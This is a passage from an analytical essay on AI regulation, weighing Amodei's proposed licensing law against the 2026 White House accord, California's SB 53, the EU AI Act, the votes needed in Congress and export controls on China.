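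Large companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that only companies with plenty of lawyers could comply, and that Amodei doesn't explain who would control the regulator. Exempting smaller companies answers part of the first complaint, though compliance costs could still discourage them from growing into frontier developers. The second complaint is more serious, because an official who can stop one company's training and allow another's has enormous power over both.

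### The accord and the laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is much weaker than the law Amodei wants. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Breaking the agreement might embarrass a company and annoy the president, but it wouldn't be illegal. The accord can spread existing good practice, but it gives a company little reason to accept a delay that a rival refuses.

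California's SB 53 has been legally binding since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and protect employees who reveal serious dangers. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using models internally, which partly answers MacCarthy and Beier's objection. But they don't need permission before training or releasing a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent for a company of OpenAI's size.

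The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could pay $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, which gives it some influence over American and Chinese developers, though a company could avoid much of this by staying out of the EU market.

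A strong US federal law would apply directly to most leading developers, but it may be hard to pass. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, it would need 11 senators and up to 40 representatives beyond the Democrats.

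Wiblin thinks Congress could pass narrower measures sooner, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Members of both parties may also support stronger export controls, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of AI incidents. Congress could attach some of these measures to must-pass bills. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that if Congress doesn't act, states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. Amodei's plan would let a state set stricter rules than the federal ones for companies that do business there.

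None of these American rules would stop a developer in China from going ahead. Amodei would therefore combine them with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Those controls could help American companies keep a large enough lead to take precautions without falling behind, but they would not make Chinese developers take any.
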